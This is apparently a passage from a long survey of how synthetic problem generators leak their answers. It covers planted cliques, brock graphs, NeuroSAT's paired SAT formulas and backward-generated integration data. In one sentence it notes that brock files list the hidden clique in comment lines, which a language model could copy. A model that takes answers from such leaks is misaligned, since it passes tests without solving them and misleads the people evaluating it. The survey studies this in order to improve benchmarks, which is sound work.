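### What leaks once degrees fail

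The total number of edges is slightly informative about whether a graph contains a planted clique. A clique of 100 adds about 2,475 edges to the expected 25 million, but the standard deviation of the total is about 3,500, so the surplus is only 0.7 standard deviations. If a test sets its threshold halfway between the expected totals with and without the clique, its false positive and false negative rates add up to about 0.73, which is weak detection. In general the surplus is about k²/(√2 · n) standard deviations, so the edge count is a reliable test only when k is well above √n.

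Filtering repeatedly by degree makes the clique easier to detect. At k = 100, discarding every vertex with a below-average degree removes half of the outsiders but only about 16 members. That leaves 84 members among roughly 5,000 vertices, which raises the ratio of clique size to the square root of the number of vertices from 1.0 to 1.2. *Finding Hidden Cliques in Linear Time with High Probability* (2010) gives an algorithm based on a more careful version of this filtering. After enough rounds, it takes the vertices with the highest remaining degrees and keeps those adjacent to at least three quarters of them. The algorithm works for cliques of about 1.26√n vertices or more.

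Eigenvectors combine all the edges at once. Suppose a matrix has +1 for each pair of vertices with an edge and −1 for each pair without one. Without planting, the matrix is random, and its largest eigenvalue is close to 2√n, or 200 for n = 10,000. A planted clique of size k adds a block of +1s with eigenvalue k. Once k exceeds √n, this block raises the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix to about k + n/k. For k = 200 that is 250, well above 200, and the largest entries of the matching eigenvector lie mostly on clique members. In the usual adjacency matrix of 0s and 1s, the first eigenvector mostly reflects the average density, so Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov used the second one in 1998. They proved that it recovers cliques of at least 10√n vertices.

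They also found a way to detect smaller cliques by running the algorithm for longer. It guesses one member of the clique and keeps only that vertex's neighbours. This removes about half of the vertices outside the clique but keeps the rest of the clique, so the ratio of the clique's size k to the square root of the number of vertices n grows by a factor of about √2. A random guess is in the clique with probability k/n, so each additional member guessed multiplies the running time by about √n. Any fixed fraction of √n needs only a constant number of guessed members, so the running time stays polynomial.

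Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari's message-passing algorithm recovers cliques down to size √(n/e), about 0.61√n, without guessing, in roughly n² log n steps. It estimates how likely each vertex is to belong to the clique, and repeatedly updates each estimate from those for the other vertices.

### Counting signed subgraphs

Examining small subgraphs is a more systematic way to look for traces of planting. One test uses the same matrix of +1s and −1s and assigns each set of three vertices the product of the entries for its three pairs. Without planting, each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the products mostly cancel when summed over all triangles. Inside a clique, every product is +1. For n = 10,000 and k = 200, the clique adds 1.3 million to the sum, which has a standard deviation of about 410,000 from chance alone. The surplus is therefore 3.2 standard deviations, but at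 k = 100 it is only 0.4.

Adding up many shapes strengthens the signal. Suppose a family contains N different shapes on v labelled vertices. The clique contributes to each of them, the noise partly cancels, and the surplus in standard deviations is roughly

(k/√n)^v · √(N/v!).

A single edge has v = 2 and N = 1, which gives the 0.7 found above for k = √n. For trees on v vertices, N is the number of labelled trees, v^(v−2). With k = √n and n very large, trees on ten vertices give a surplus of about 5.2.

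If N grows like c^v · v!, the expression becomes (k√c/√n)^v, which grows with v when k is above √(n/c) and shrinks when k is below it. For trees, c = e, so the threshold is √(n/e), which is also the threshold for message passing. Specialists had long understood message passing as a way of counting signed trees.

Kunisky and Mao proved that this threshold holds for large families of connected shapes, then looked for a richer family that a program can still count quickly. They used graphs of treewidth at most two, which are trees assembled from pieces that connect in series or in parallel, like simple electrical circuits. For this family, c is about 9.07, which lowers the threshold to 0.332√n. In a graph with a million vertices, the threshold drops from 607 members to 332.

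Checking every placement of a shape would take about n^v steps. Kunisky and Mao avoid this by colouring the vertices at random and counting only copies in which every vertex has a different colour. The program can then build the counts from smaller pieces. For shapes of treewidth two, these steps are matrix multiplications, so the running time is n^(ω+o(1)), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. To recover the clique, the algorithm scores each vertex by counting the shapes that pass through it, then corrects the resulting list using a part of the graph it had set aside.

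When the paper appeared in September 2026, the best bound on ω was about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4 and formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean. With ω = 9/4, the algorithm takes about n^2.25 steps, which is fewer than Kunisky and Mao could show but more than the n² steps it would take if ω were 2.

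The difference matters because Deshpande and Montanari had asked whether 0.61√n is a fundamental limit for algorithms that take little longer than n² steps, about the time needed to read the input. *Hard Optimization Problems have Soft Edges* (2022) reported no algorithm this fast that found smaller cliques. If ω were 2, Kunisky and Mao's method would find them in about n² steps. With ω at 9/4 it takes longer, so the question remains open. The nearest result combines signed trees with guessing one member of the clique, and reaches 0.43√n in about n^2.04 steps.

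### Low-degree polynomials and the √n barrier

A sum of products of matrix entries is a polynomial, and its degree is the number of edges in the largest shape it counts. The edge count has degree 1 and the triangle count has degree 3. Polynomials of degree around log n can approximate the eigenvector and message-passing methods. Wein argues that low-degree polynomials tend to capture the best known tools for problems of this kind. These polynomials provably fail when k is far below √n.

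The formula for the surplus shows where the difficulty lies. Let k = n^(1/2−ε) for some small fixed ε. There are 2^(v(v−1)/2) graphs on v labelled vertices, so even a family containing all of them has a surplus of at most

(2^(v/4) / n^ε)^v

standard deviations. This stays below one until v reaches 4ε log₂ n. A useful statistic therefore has to count shapes whose number of vertices grows with log n, and there have to be so many of these shapes that most have far more edges than a tree. One such statistic is the number of cliques slightly larger than 2 log₂ n. It has a degree of order (log n)² and detects the planting, but nobody knows how to compute it in polynomial time.

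Several other classes of algorithm fail in the same range, including the statistical query algorithms from the previous section, a standard random-walk search and a powerful hierarchy of convex relaxations. These failures do not prove that every fast algorithm fails. Wein warns against overconfidence in predictions from low-degree polynomials and discusses known counterexamples. Gaussian elimination on parity formulas shows that an algebraic method can succeed where algorithms like these fail, though no one has found a comparable method for cliques.

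The barrier is also less useful at practical sizes than the theory suggests, since "far below √n" describes very large graphs. For n = 10,000, 0.332√n is 33, while cliques of up to about 27 may occur by chance, which leaves a generator few clique sizes in between.

### Other host graphs leak in other ways

The statistic that reveals a planted clique depends on the graph around it. Avrachenkov and colleagues planted cliques in random geometric graphs, where vertices have random positions and nearby vertices are joined by an edge. The degree rule works only if the clique is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest degrees. Counting common neighbours works much better, and can find even a single planted edge once the average degree is somewhat above log n, because a planted edge usually connects distant vertices with no common neighbours, while nearby vertices normally have some.

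In *On Finding Randomly Planted Cliques in Arbitrary Graphs*, Agrimonti, Bressan and D'Orsi (2025) took an arbitrary host graph and made a random fraction c of its vertices into a clique. Each member gains edges to about a fraction c of the vertices it wasn't already connected to, so degrees still help identify the clique if no vertex starts out connected to nearly all the others. Without this condition, degrees can be useless. Agrimonti and colleagues constructed host graphs in which clique members are no more common among the highest-degree vertices than in the graph as a whole.

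### Hiding the clique by adjusting degrees

A designer can also keep the random graph and remove the surplus degree of the clique's vertices. Brockington and Culberson (1993) wrote such a generator for a public challenge run by DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics and computer science. Their "brock" graphs became standard tests for clique solvers.

The generator makes edges between members and outsiders slightly rarer. Let q be the overall edge density and y the probability of an edge between a member and an outsider. A member has the same expected degree as in a random graph if

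(k − 1) + y(n − k) = q(n − 1).

For n = 10,000, k = 800 and q = 1/2, this gives y = 0.457. The probability of an edge between two outsiders rises slightly, to 0.504, which keeps their degrees and the total edge count at the expected values. This adjustment is the first of the generator's four hiding levels.

Pairs of vertices still reveal the clique, much as pairs of literals revealed the planted answer in 3-SAT formulas with balanced literals. In the same example, two clique members have about 2,716 common neighbours and two outsiders have about 2,501, a difference of five standard deviations. A greedy solver can use this difference once it has found one member, because the other members have high degrees among that member's neighbours.

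The second level balances the degrees at that later stage, among the neighbours of one known member. The third and fourth do so after two and three correct choices. But the generator can only adjust the density of edges between the groups, so balancing a later stage unbalances the first. Members then start out with too few neighbours. The generator's equations give these average degrees:

| Hiding level | n = 10,000, k = 800, density 0.5: members / others | n = 800, k = 23, density 0.65: members / others |
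|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain planting) | 5,400 / 5,000 | 527 / 519 |
| 1 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 519 / 519 |
| 2 | 4,371 / 5,140 | 515.5 / 519.5 |

For the large clique, the second level reveals more than plain planting does. The degree gap between the groups is about 770 instead of 400, and picking the 800 vertices with the lowest degrees would recover the clique exactly.

In the benchmark graphs the effect is much smaller. *Dynamic Local Search for the Maximum Clique Problem* (2011, first published in 2006) examined brock800_1, a graph with 800 vertices and a hidden clique of 23. Degrees averaged 515 in the clique and 519 overall, which matches the second level. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so low degrees are only a weak clue. IRIDIA's *DIMACS benchmark set*, a collection kept by a Brussels research laboratory, describes all brock cliques as hidden among low-degree vertices,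 but its table supports this only for the 800-vertex graphs. In the 400-vertex graphs the median degrees are equal, and in the 200-vertex graphs the clique's median is slightly higher.

### Did solvers exploit the over-correction?

The camouflage worked against solvers that tend to choose high-degree vertices. Reactive local search, a leading method of the time, found the best known clique, with 68 vertices, in an unplanted random graph of 1,000 vertices. In two brock graphs of 800 vertices, it found only cliques of 21 vertices, although the hidden ones had 24 and 26.

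*Dynamic Local Search for the Maximum Clique Problem* countered this by penalising vertices that keep appearing in the cliques its solver tries. Without penalties, the search had a misleading preference for high-degree vertices. With the best penalty setting for brock800_1, how often a vertex appeared hardly depended on its degree, and the solver found the hidden clique in all 100 runs. But the setting had to suit brock graphs of that size, so the designers were already adapting the solver to the generator.

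Pullan (2006), in *Phased local search for the maximum clique problem*, automated the tuning and explained it more fully. He says that a greedy search favouring lower-degree vertices is efficient for the brock family because the hidden cliques tend to contain such vertices. Over-correction therefore created a signal that solver designers recognised and used, although the measurements on brock800_1 suggest that most of the benefit came from ignoring degrees.

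Another solver's results suggest that the hidden clique leaves traces beyond the degrees. QUALEX-MS scores vertices by solving an optimisation problem over the whole graph. It found the hidden clique in all twelve brock graphs, and on three of the four largest it was faster than dynamic local search. It did worse on unplanted random graphs, finding cliques of 64 vertices instead of 68 in a 1,000-vertex graph and 72 instead of 78 in a 2,000-vertex graph. If the brock graphs looked random in every respect, one would expect it to struggle on them too. It may do better on them partly because the hidden cliques are larger than those that arise by chance.

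Matching degrees does little to hide a clique from eigenvector methods. For n = 10,000 and k = 200, the first hiding level raises the eigenvalue that the clique contributes from 200 to about 204. Other ways of matching degrees have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Challenges of MaxClique* (2018) uses two outsiders to compensate for each edge it adds to the clique. One way is to remove an edge between each of two members and a different outsider, then join the two members to each other and the two outsiders to each other. This leaves all four degrees unchanged, but the clique is still a dense block in the matrix. An adversary could instead inspect the random graph first and plant the clique on low-degree vertices. *How to hide a clique?* (2020) shows that for cliques of order √n, a polynomial-time algorithm still finds the largest clique with high probability, whichever vertices the adversary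 picks.

The brock files also leak their cliques in a way that adjusting the edges could not prevent. IRIDIA lists the hidden cliques of brock400_4, with 33 members, and brock800_4, with 26. Seventeen members of the second clique have numbers up to 400, and all seventeen also belong to the first, though chance would account for only one or two. Brockington and Culberson's program draws the clique members before anything else, so the two runs probably started from the same random seed. Someone who had solved the smaller graph could search for a clique among those 33 vertices in the larger one and get 17 of its 26 members. On average, fewer than one vertex outside the clique is adjacent to all seventeen, so the other nine members can be found almost immediately. The program also prints the full list of members in comment lines at the top of each file. Conventional solvers skip comments, but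 a language model given the whole file could copy the answer.

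## Neural SAT solvers: training on nearly identical pairs

Generators of planted formulas and cliques have to hide a solution. When a network only learns to predict whether a formula is satisfiable, the generator has to hide just that one bit, which clause counts or clause lengths can reveal.

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, designed a generator to prevent this. They wanted to test whether a neural network could learn to solve SAT from yes/no labels alone. Their generator, SR(n), produces pairs of formulas on n variables that differ in a single literal. One formula in each pair is satisfiable and the other is not.

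### How SR(n) builds a pair

1. Draw a clause length k, which is at least 2 and averages a little over 4.
2. Pick k different variables at random and negate each with probability 1/2.
3. Add the clause to the formula and run a conventional SAT solver. If the formula still has a solution, go back to step 1.
4. Once the solver reports that there is no solution, keep the formula as the unsatisfiable twin.
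5. Copy it and flip one literal in the last clause to get the satisfiable twin.

The last step needs no solver. The formula had solutions before the last clause was added, and all of them must violate that clause, or the formula would still be satisfiable. Each of these solutions therefore makes every literal in the clause false, so negating any one literal makes the clause true under all of them. The satisfiable twin has exactly these solutions.

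The unsatisfiable formula in each pair comes from forward generation, and the other is satisfiable by construction, so nobody chooses an answer in advance. With 40 variables, each formula has about 200 clauses and 1,000 literals, and the two formulas differ in only one literal.

### Why counting hardly helps

Both twins have the same number of variables and clauses, the same clause lengths and the same number of occurrences of each variable. A rule that uses only these quantities gives both twins the same answer and is right about exactly one of them, so its accuracy on complete pairs is 50%.

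Only the signs differ. Suppose that, outside the last clause, the flipped variable appears d more times with the sign that the solutions make true than with the other sign. The last clause lowers this lead to d − 1 in the unsatisfiable twin and raises it to d + 1 in the satisfiable one. If one adds up the squared leads of all variables, the satisfiable twin's total is therefore larger by

(d + 1)² − (d − 1)² = 4d.

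The literal bias of naively planted formulas suggests that d is about 2 on average for 40 variables, which makes the difference about 8. But the total has a standard deviation of more than 200 across formulas, so a rule based on the total would be right only about 51% of the time.

The position of the flipped literal is a better clue. It is always in the last clause, and in the version that *G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) uses to benchmark neural SAT solvers, it is always the first literal of that clause. A program that reads the formula in order could check whether this literal has the sign that is more common elsewhere, and answer "satisfiable" if it does. By the same rough estimate, it would be right about 60% of the time. Shuffling the clauses and the literals within them removes this clue.

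### What the pairs cost

The solver has to run after every new clause. Li and colleagues made 100,000 pairs with 10 to 40 variables and an average of 148 clauses, which would take about 15 million solver calls using the steps above. A generator could avoid most of these calls. Adding clauses never restores a solution, so it could draw a long list of clauses and use binary search to find the first one that makes the formula unsatisfiable, with about eight calls per pair. But the solver still has to prove that one formula in each pair has no solution, so SR(n) cannot produce formulas that are too hard for its solver.

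The twins also have to stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. Otherwise, the training formula most similar to a test formula could be its twin, which has the opposite label. A model that copied that label would then score below chance, and one that reversed it would score above chance without solving anything. Li and colleagues avoid this by generating whole pairs for each set, with 80,000 pairs for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

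### What NeuroSAT learned from one bit

Selsam and colleagues trained a graph neural network called NeuroSAT on these pairs. It represents a formula as a graph with one node for each literal and each clause, and stores a vector at every node. In each iteration, every clause updates its vector using the vectors of its literals, and then every literal updates its vector using those of its clauses and its negation. After 26 iterations, the network computes a vote from each literal's vector and averages the votes to get its answer. Reordering the clauses or renaming the variables doesn't change the result, so NeuroSAT can't use the clue in the last clause.

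In 2018, NeuroSAT classified 85% of SR(40) formulas correctly. It was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. To read solutions out of the network, the researchers sorted the literal vectors into two clusters, set the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, and then tried the reverse. This gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. The network had therefore found a solution for nearly every formula it correctly called satisfiable, and a shortcut to the label could not have supplied those solutions.

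NeuroSAT's "unsatisfiable" answers are less reliable than its "satisfiable" ones. It answers "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it finds a solution, then switches to "satisfiable" with high confidence. On SR(40), about 78% of its "unsatisfiable" answers were correct.

The network also solved formulas unlike those it had trained on. It solved 25% of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when run for four times as many iterations as in training, and under 10% without the extra iterations. Selsam and colleagues then translated four kinds of graph problem, including colouring and clique detection, into SAT. They recovered solutions for 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas, although the underlying graphs had only ten vertices.

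### A planted contradiction gets past the pairing

Another experiment in the same paper shows that pairing alone doesn't force a network to search. Selsam and colleagues planted a small contradiction, a set of three to nine clauses that cannot all be true, in every unsatisfiable formula. They started each formula with a harmless version of the contradiction, with one literal flipped, and added random clauses until no solution remained. They then flipped a literal in the last clause to make the formula satisfiable again, and replaced the harmless version with the real contradiction to create the unsatisfiable twin.

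These twins also differ in only one literal, so counts again don't help tell them apart. Yet the same kind of network reached 100% accuracy, apparently by recognising the planted contradictions, of which the dataset had only three. The researchers did not expect it to recognise other contradictions. Pairing removes the clues in counts, but a small pattern that appears in only one of the twins can still reveal the label.

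### Formula families without twins

G4SATBench compares SR with six other families of formulas that are not generated in nearly identical pairs. On medium-sized formulas, NeuroSAT predicted satisfiability with 78% accuracy for SR, 85% for random 3-SAT and more than 99% for three of the other families. Li and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on SR to the tiny difference between the formulas in each pair.

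The high scores may partly come from leaks. One of the three families imitates the way variables in industrial formulas cluster into communities. According to its published settings, a formula has 13 to 15 clauses per variable, and its clauses have either four or five literals. A fixed assignment satisfies a random clause of k literals with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average

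2ⁿ (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ

solutions. For 120 variables and four literals per clause, this is at most about 0.00000003. For five literals, it is at least 200 billion, and the density is well below the value of about 21 at which random 5-SAT formulas stop having solutions. Clause length should therefore almost determine the label.

The benchmark results are consistent with this. NeuroSAT predicted satisfiability in this family with 99.6% accuracy, but when trained to find solutions, it found them for at most 71% of the satisfiable formulas. A solver that found solutions at that rate and answered "unsatisfiable" otherwise would be about 85% accurate. The experiments don't establish that the networks used clause length, but predicting the label was clearly easier than finding a solution.

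Li and colleagues tested two networks on unfamiliar families. The networks mostly did poorly, but they transferred better after training on SR than after training on other families. This would be expected if SR offers fewer shortcuts, but the pairing may not be the only cause, because SR formulas also mix many clause lengths.

### Small changes that fool the network

In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Geisler, Sommer and colleagues altered formulas in ways that could not change whether they were satisfiable. In satisfiable formulas, they added or removed literals but kept at least one literal in every clause true under a known solution. In unsatisfiable formulas, they removed literals or added clauses, neither of which can create a solution. They used NeuroSAT's gradients to search for the changes most likely to make it give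 the wrong answer.

An attack that altered 0.2% of the literals, about one in a formula of average size, made NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables. When the attack altered 5% of the literals, NeuroSAT missed more than 80%, while random changes of the same size lowered its accuracy only from 79% to 74%. Further training that included altered formulas raised overall accuracy under attack only from 50% to 54%.

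Geisler and colleagues suspect that NeuroSAT relies on spurious features or has learned only an easier sub-problem, but they also consider that it may lack the capacity to do better. The errors on satisfiable formulas could also have another cause. Removing true literals and adding false ones pushes the literal counts away from the solution, as in deceptive planting, which also misleads genuine local search. The errors on unsatisfiable formulas are harder to explain this way. Deleting up to 5% of the literals fooled NeuroSAT in 30% of cases, even though no solution existed. Its "satisfiable" answers therefore don't always depend on finding a valid assignment.

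### An approximate MaxSAT solver

In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) conclude that these networks behave much like approximate solvers for MaxSAT, the task of satisfying as many clauses as possible. In an SR formula with 40 variables, a random assignment violates about 21 of 228 clauses. As the network iterates, the number of violated clauses drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Li and colleagues had seen similar behaviour, including in a network trained only on yes/no labels. They compared it to greedy local search and found no sign that the networks had learned to backtrack.

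Mojžíšek and colleagues trained one network on assignments instead of labels. It solved 79% of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, and on 96% of the unsatisfiable ones it found an assignment that violated only one clause. That is the best possible result, because these formulas became unsatisfiable only when the last clause was added, and the earlier solutions violate just that clause. The network thus runs the same search on both formulas in a pair, and the answer depends on whether it gets from one violated clause to none.

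The pairs therefore probably did force NeuroSAT to search, since its only training signal was a label that simple counts could not predict. Networks trained on assignments do not need the unsatisfiable twins. In another comparison by Mojžíšek and colleagues, networks trained only on satisfiable formulas solved 76% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, while networks trained on both kinds solved 71%.

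A network can score well on the pairs by answering "unsatisfiable" whenever its search fails, so the pairs don't test whether it can establish that a formula has no solution. Its accuracy can also overstate how well it searches. The network that solved 79% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables solved 17% with 200 and 3% with 400, but its yes/no accuracy at 400 was still 51.5%. Training on formulas with up to 100 variables raised the share solved at 400 variables to 36.5%.

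The size of the test formulas also matters when comparing scores. NeuroSAT scored 96% on the easy SR set in G4SATBench, compared with 85% in the original paper. Mojžíšek and colleagues point out that the benchmark's test formulas have 10 to 40 variables, while those in the original test all had 40.

### Formulas the networks cannot tell apart

Some pairs are impossible for these networks to separate, whatever their training. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give a small example with three constraints:

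x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂, x₂ ≠ x₃.

Setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false satisfies all three constraints. Changing the last one to x₂ = x₃ makes them contradictory. Each constraint becomes two clauses of two literals. For example, x₂ ≠ x₃ becomes (x₂ ∨ x₃) and (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃). In both formulas, every literal appears in exactly two clauses. If all literals start with the same vector, as they do in NeuroSAT, they receive the same messages in every iteration, so their vectors stay identical and the network gives both formulas the same answer. Starting from different random vectors, as Mojžíšek and colleagues do, can prevent this.

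The problem also affects hard formulas. SAT remains NP-complete when every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses, but a network of this kind cannot distinguish any two such formulas with the same number of variables. Peltonen and Wattenhofer also construct pairs of 3-SAT formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that even more powerful graph networks cannot tell apart.

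Randomly generated formulas rarely have this much symmetry. To test when symmetry matters, Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas, required all literals that a network could not tell apart to have the same truth value, and checked whether a solution remained. If none remains, the network cannot output a satisfying assignment. Nearly all random formulas from G4SATBench passed, usually after three or four iterations. Of 448 satisfiable formulas from SAT competitions, which include industrial problems and puzzles designed to be hard, only 234 passed. Even a perfect score on random pairs would therefore be weak evidence of how a network performs on formulas like these.

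## Integrals and Lyapunov functions: problems built backwards from solutions

NeuroSAT's generator had to hide only a one-bit answer. When the answer is a whole formula, the problem can reveal the formula's length or contain pieces of it. François Charton co-wrote two papers, five years apart, that trained neural networks on problems derived from random formulas. In the first, on integrals, the test results showed the effects of the generators. The second, on the stability of dynamical systems, tried to remove the leaks in advance.

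### Three ways to generate integrals

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to convert a function, written as a string of symbols, into its integral, written the same way. Differentiating a candidate integral shows whether it is correct, so the model could generate up to 50 candidates per problem, and the problem counted as solved if any was correct.

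All the data started from random functions with at most 15 operations. Their building blocks were x, the whole numbers from −5 to 5 except zero, the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as exp and sin. Three generators turned these functions into problems with known answers:

- **Forward:** the computer algebra system SymPy integrates a random function. This gave 20 million training pairs.
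- **Backward:** the generator differentiates a random function. This gave 40 million pairs.
- **By parts:** the generator draws two functions F and G and computes their derivatives f and g. If it already knows the integral of fG, it gets the integral of Fg from the rule ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. This gave another 20 million pairs.

For example, if F = x and G = −cos x, then f = 1 and g = sin x. The integral of fG is −sin x, so the integral of x sin x is −x cos x + sin x. Repeating the step gives the integrals of x² sin x, x³ sin x and so on, without using SymPy.

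### Short problems with long answers, and the reverse

Like x³ sin x, the function x⁵ sin x is a short problem that the backward generator misses. Its integral has six terms:

−x⁵ cos x + 5x⁴ sin x + 20x³ cos x − 60x² sin x − 120x cos x + 120 sin x.

In the notation the model reads, the problem has 7 symbols and the answer has about 60. Even when factored, the answer takes about two dozen operations, while the random functions have at most 15.

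Differentiation usually makes expressions longer, because the chain rule and the product rule copy parts of the function. The derivative of sin(sin(sin x)), for instance, is

cos(sin(sin x)) · cos(sin x) · cos x,

which has 11 symbols where the original has 4. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, gives a similar example with four sines and notes that the length of a derivative typically grows with the square of the length of the function.

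The average lengths in the three datasets, in symbols, reflect this:

| Generator | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 19 | 50 |
| Backward | 70 | 21 |
| By parts | 18 | 26 |

A model trained only on problems built backwards from their solutions can learn that integrals are short, which rules out most candidate answers without identifying the correct one.

The derivative above also contains a near-copy of its answer. Replacing the outer cosine in the first factor with a sine gives the original function. This is a legitimate method, and calculus students do much the same when they integrate by substitution. But it works far more often on backward data than it would on a typical collection of integrals.

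### Testing each model on the other generators

Lample and Charton trained models on different combinations of the data and tested each on problems from all three generators. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 50 candidates.

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
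| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The backward-trained model was almost perfect on problems from its own generator. It solved about one in four forward problems and failed on simple functions like x⁵ sin x. Lample and Charton argue that this apparent failure to generalise is "in fact a consequence of data generation". The model learns from backward data that integration shortens expressions, which is wrong for forward data. They also rule out plain memorisation, because 40 million examples are a tiny share of about 10³⁴ possible expressions.

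Training on all three datasets closed the gap, but Barket and colleagues ask whether this cured the overfitting or only taught the model both sets of patterns. Their worry is plausible because a problem's length often shows which generator made it. No forward problem has more than 69 symbols, while backward problems average 70. A model could learn to write long answers to short problems and short answers to long ones.

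Davis points to problems that would help settle this, made by adding a typical forward problem to a typical backward one. None of the generators would produce such a sum. A calculus student would integrate the two parts separately, but a model that had learned a different method for each generator might fail.

### The comparison with Mathematica

In the paper, the transformer beat commercial software on a set of 500 integrals. It solved 99.6% of them, or 98.4% when it could propose only one candidate. Mathematica solved 84.0% with 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. Allowing Mathematica three minutes per problem raised its score only to 84.6%.

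All 500 problems came from the backward generator. Lample and Charton left out forward problems because a computer algebra system had solved every one of them by construction. That is a fair reason, but the comparison then covered only the kind of problem that made up half of the model's training data.

Davis therefore narrows the claim to say that the model outperforms Mathematica on very long functions whose integrals are much shorter and contain no constants other than small whole numbers. He calls this a special class of problem that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to prioritise.

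Data from Maple support him. Barket and colleagues describe a test suite that Maple's developers built partly from users' requests and bug reports. In the suite's 8,174 problems in which both the function and its integral are elementary, the function has 2.6 operands on average and the integral has 6.5. By this rough measure, the problems that users care about resemble forward data more than backward data.

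Davis also lists problems that the generators would practically never produce. One is

sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)),

which equals 1 and therefore has the integral x. Charton told him that the system did not simplify its input at that stage and could not have solved such problems.

Planting also guarantees that an answer exists. Most complicated random functions have no elementary integral. For such a function, Mathematica would stop without an answer or run out of time, while the transformer would output a wrong answer. Differentiating that output can reveal the error, but only if the software can determine whether two complicated expressions are equal.

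The guarantee mattered even more for differential equations, which Lample and Charton also generated backward. Mathematica's search also covered solutions with special functions, such as Bessel functions. The model only had to handle elementary functions, and every test problem had an elementary solution. Davis calls this an entirely unfair advantage.

### Near-duplicates between training and test data

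A high score also means less if the model has already seen almost the same problem. In a 2020 update to *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) checked the integration data for such overlaps. They replaced every number with the same placeholder and every minus sign with a plus sign. After that, 25% of the backward test problems, 65% of the forward ones and 76% of the by-parts ones also occurred in the training data.

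These overlaps explain only part of the high scores. Even if the forward-trained model had solved every near-duplicate, so that all its errors fell on the unique problems, it would still have solved about 89% of the unique forward problems. By the same calculation, the backward-trained model would have solved over 99% of the unique backward problems.

Near-duplicates don't always have similar answers, either. This method treats x³ sin x and x⁵ sin x as the same problem, although their integrals have four and six terms. It also equates 1/(x² + 1), which integrates to an arctangent, with 1/(x² − 1), which integrates to logarithms. In another experiment, Piotrowski and colleagues trained networks to simplify polynomials and removed test problems that differed from training problems only in variable names. Accuracy fell by one or two percentage points.

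### Shortcut or unfamiliar data?

The low score of the forward-trained model on backward problems needs no shortcut to explain it. These problems are hard for SymPy too, which solved only about 30% of them. Many are also longer than anything the model saw in training. The model even solved some functions that SymPy could not, such as

x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1,

which integrates to x² tan x + x. It had therefore learned more than to imitate the program that labelled its data.

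The backward-trained model probably did badly on forward problems because their answers are long. Backward answers average 21 symbols with a standard deviation of 8, so the integral of x⁵ sin x, which takes about 60 symbols, is about five standard deviations above the average. Difficulty can't explain the poor results, since the forward problems are short and SymPy solved all of them.

However, the model does not seem to follow a fixed rule that integrals are shorter than the functions being integrated. It solved 59.2% of the by-parts problems, whose answers are usually longer than the problems themselves. These answers average 26 symbols, close to the length of the answers it was trained to write. The absolute length of the answer may matter more than whether integration shortens the expression. Sorting the forward problems by answer length would test this. If the backward-trained model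 solved most of those with answers of about 20 symbols, length would be the main obstacle.

A model that prefers short answers still has to find the right formula, so the preference is a bias rather than a full shortcut. Lample and Charton are probably right that the gap comes from the data, but that doesn't answer Davis's point that high scores on backward problems show little about integration in general.

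Davis raises another possible shortcut that he says nobody seems to have tested. The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, and a differentiation program probably always writes them in the same order. A model could learn to rely on this order and fail on problems that use any of the other five orders. Shuffling the factors in the test problems would show whether it has.

Other failures have little to do with length. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) reports that the neural integrator often fails on slightly altered versions or combinations of problems it can solve, despite near-perfect test scores. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) uses a similar test to compare Lample and Charton's approach with a transformer that chooses one integration step at a time. The test multiplies the inputs and outputs of functions such as sin and exp by random whole numbers.

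Barket and colleagues tried to repair the data. Their generator is based on the Risch algorithm, which determines whether a function has an elementary integral and finds it if so. The generator uses the algorithm's conditions in reverse to construct functions that are certain to have one. Its settings also control length, so problems need not be consistently longer or shorter than their answers. For testing, Shafiq and colleagues recommend problems that don't come from any of these generators, such as the more than 72,000 that accompany the integration program RUBI.

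### Lyapunov functions

A dynamical system describes how a state x moves over time through an equation ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the velocity. Suppose the system is at rest at the origin. This resting point is stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays close. In 1892, Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that this holds if there is a function V such that

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else,
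- V(x) grows without limit as x moves away from the origin, and
- ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 everywhere.

The gradient ∇V is the vector of V's partial derivatives and points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The last condition therefore means that V never increases along a trajectory.

Nobody knows a general method for finding a Lyapunov function V. Existing solvers handle small polynomial systems by searching for a V that is a sum of squares. Alfarano and colleagues wanted to train a transformer on far more systems than these solvers could handle, so they chose each V first and built a system around it.

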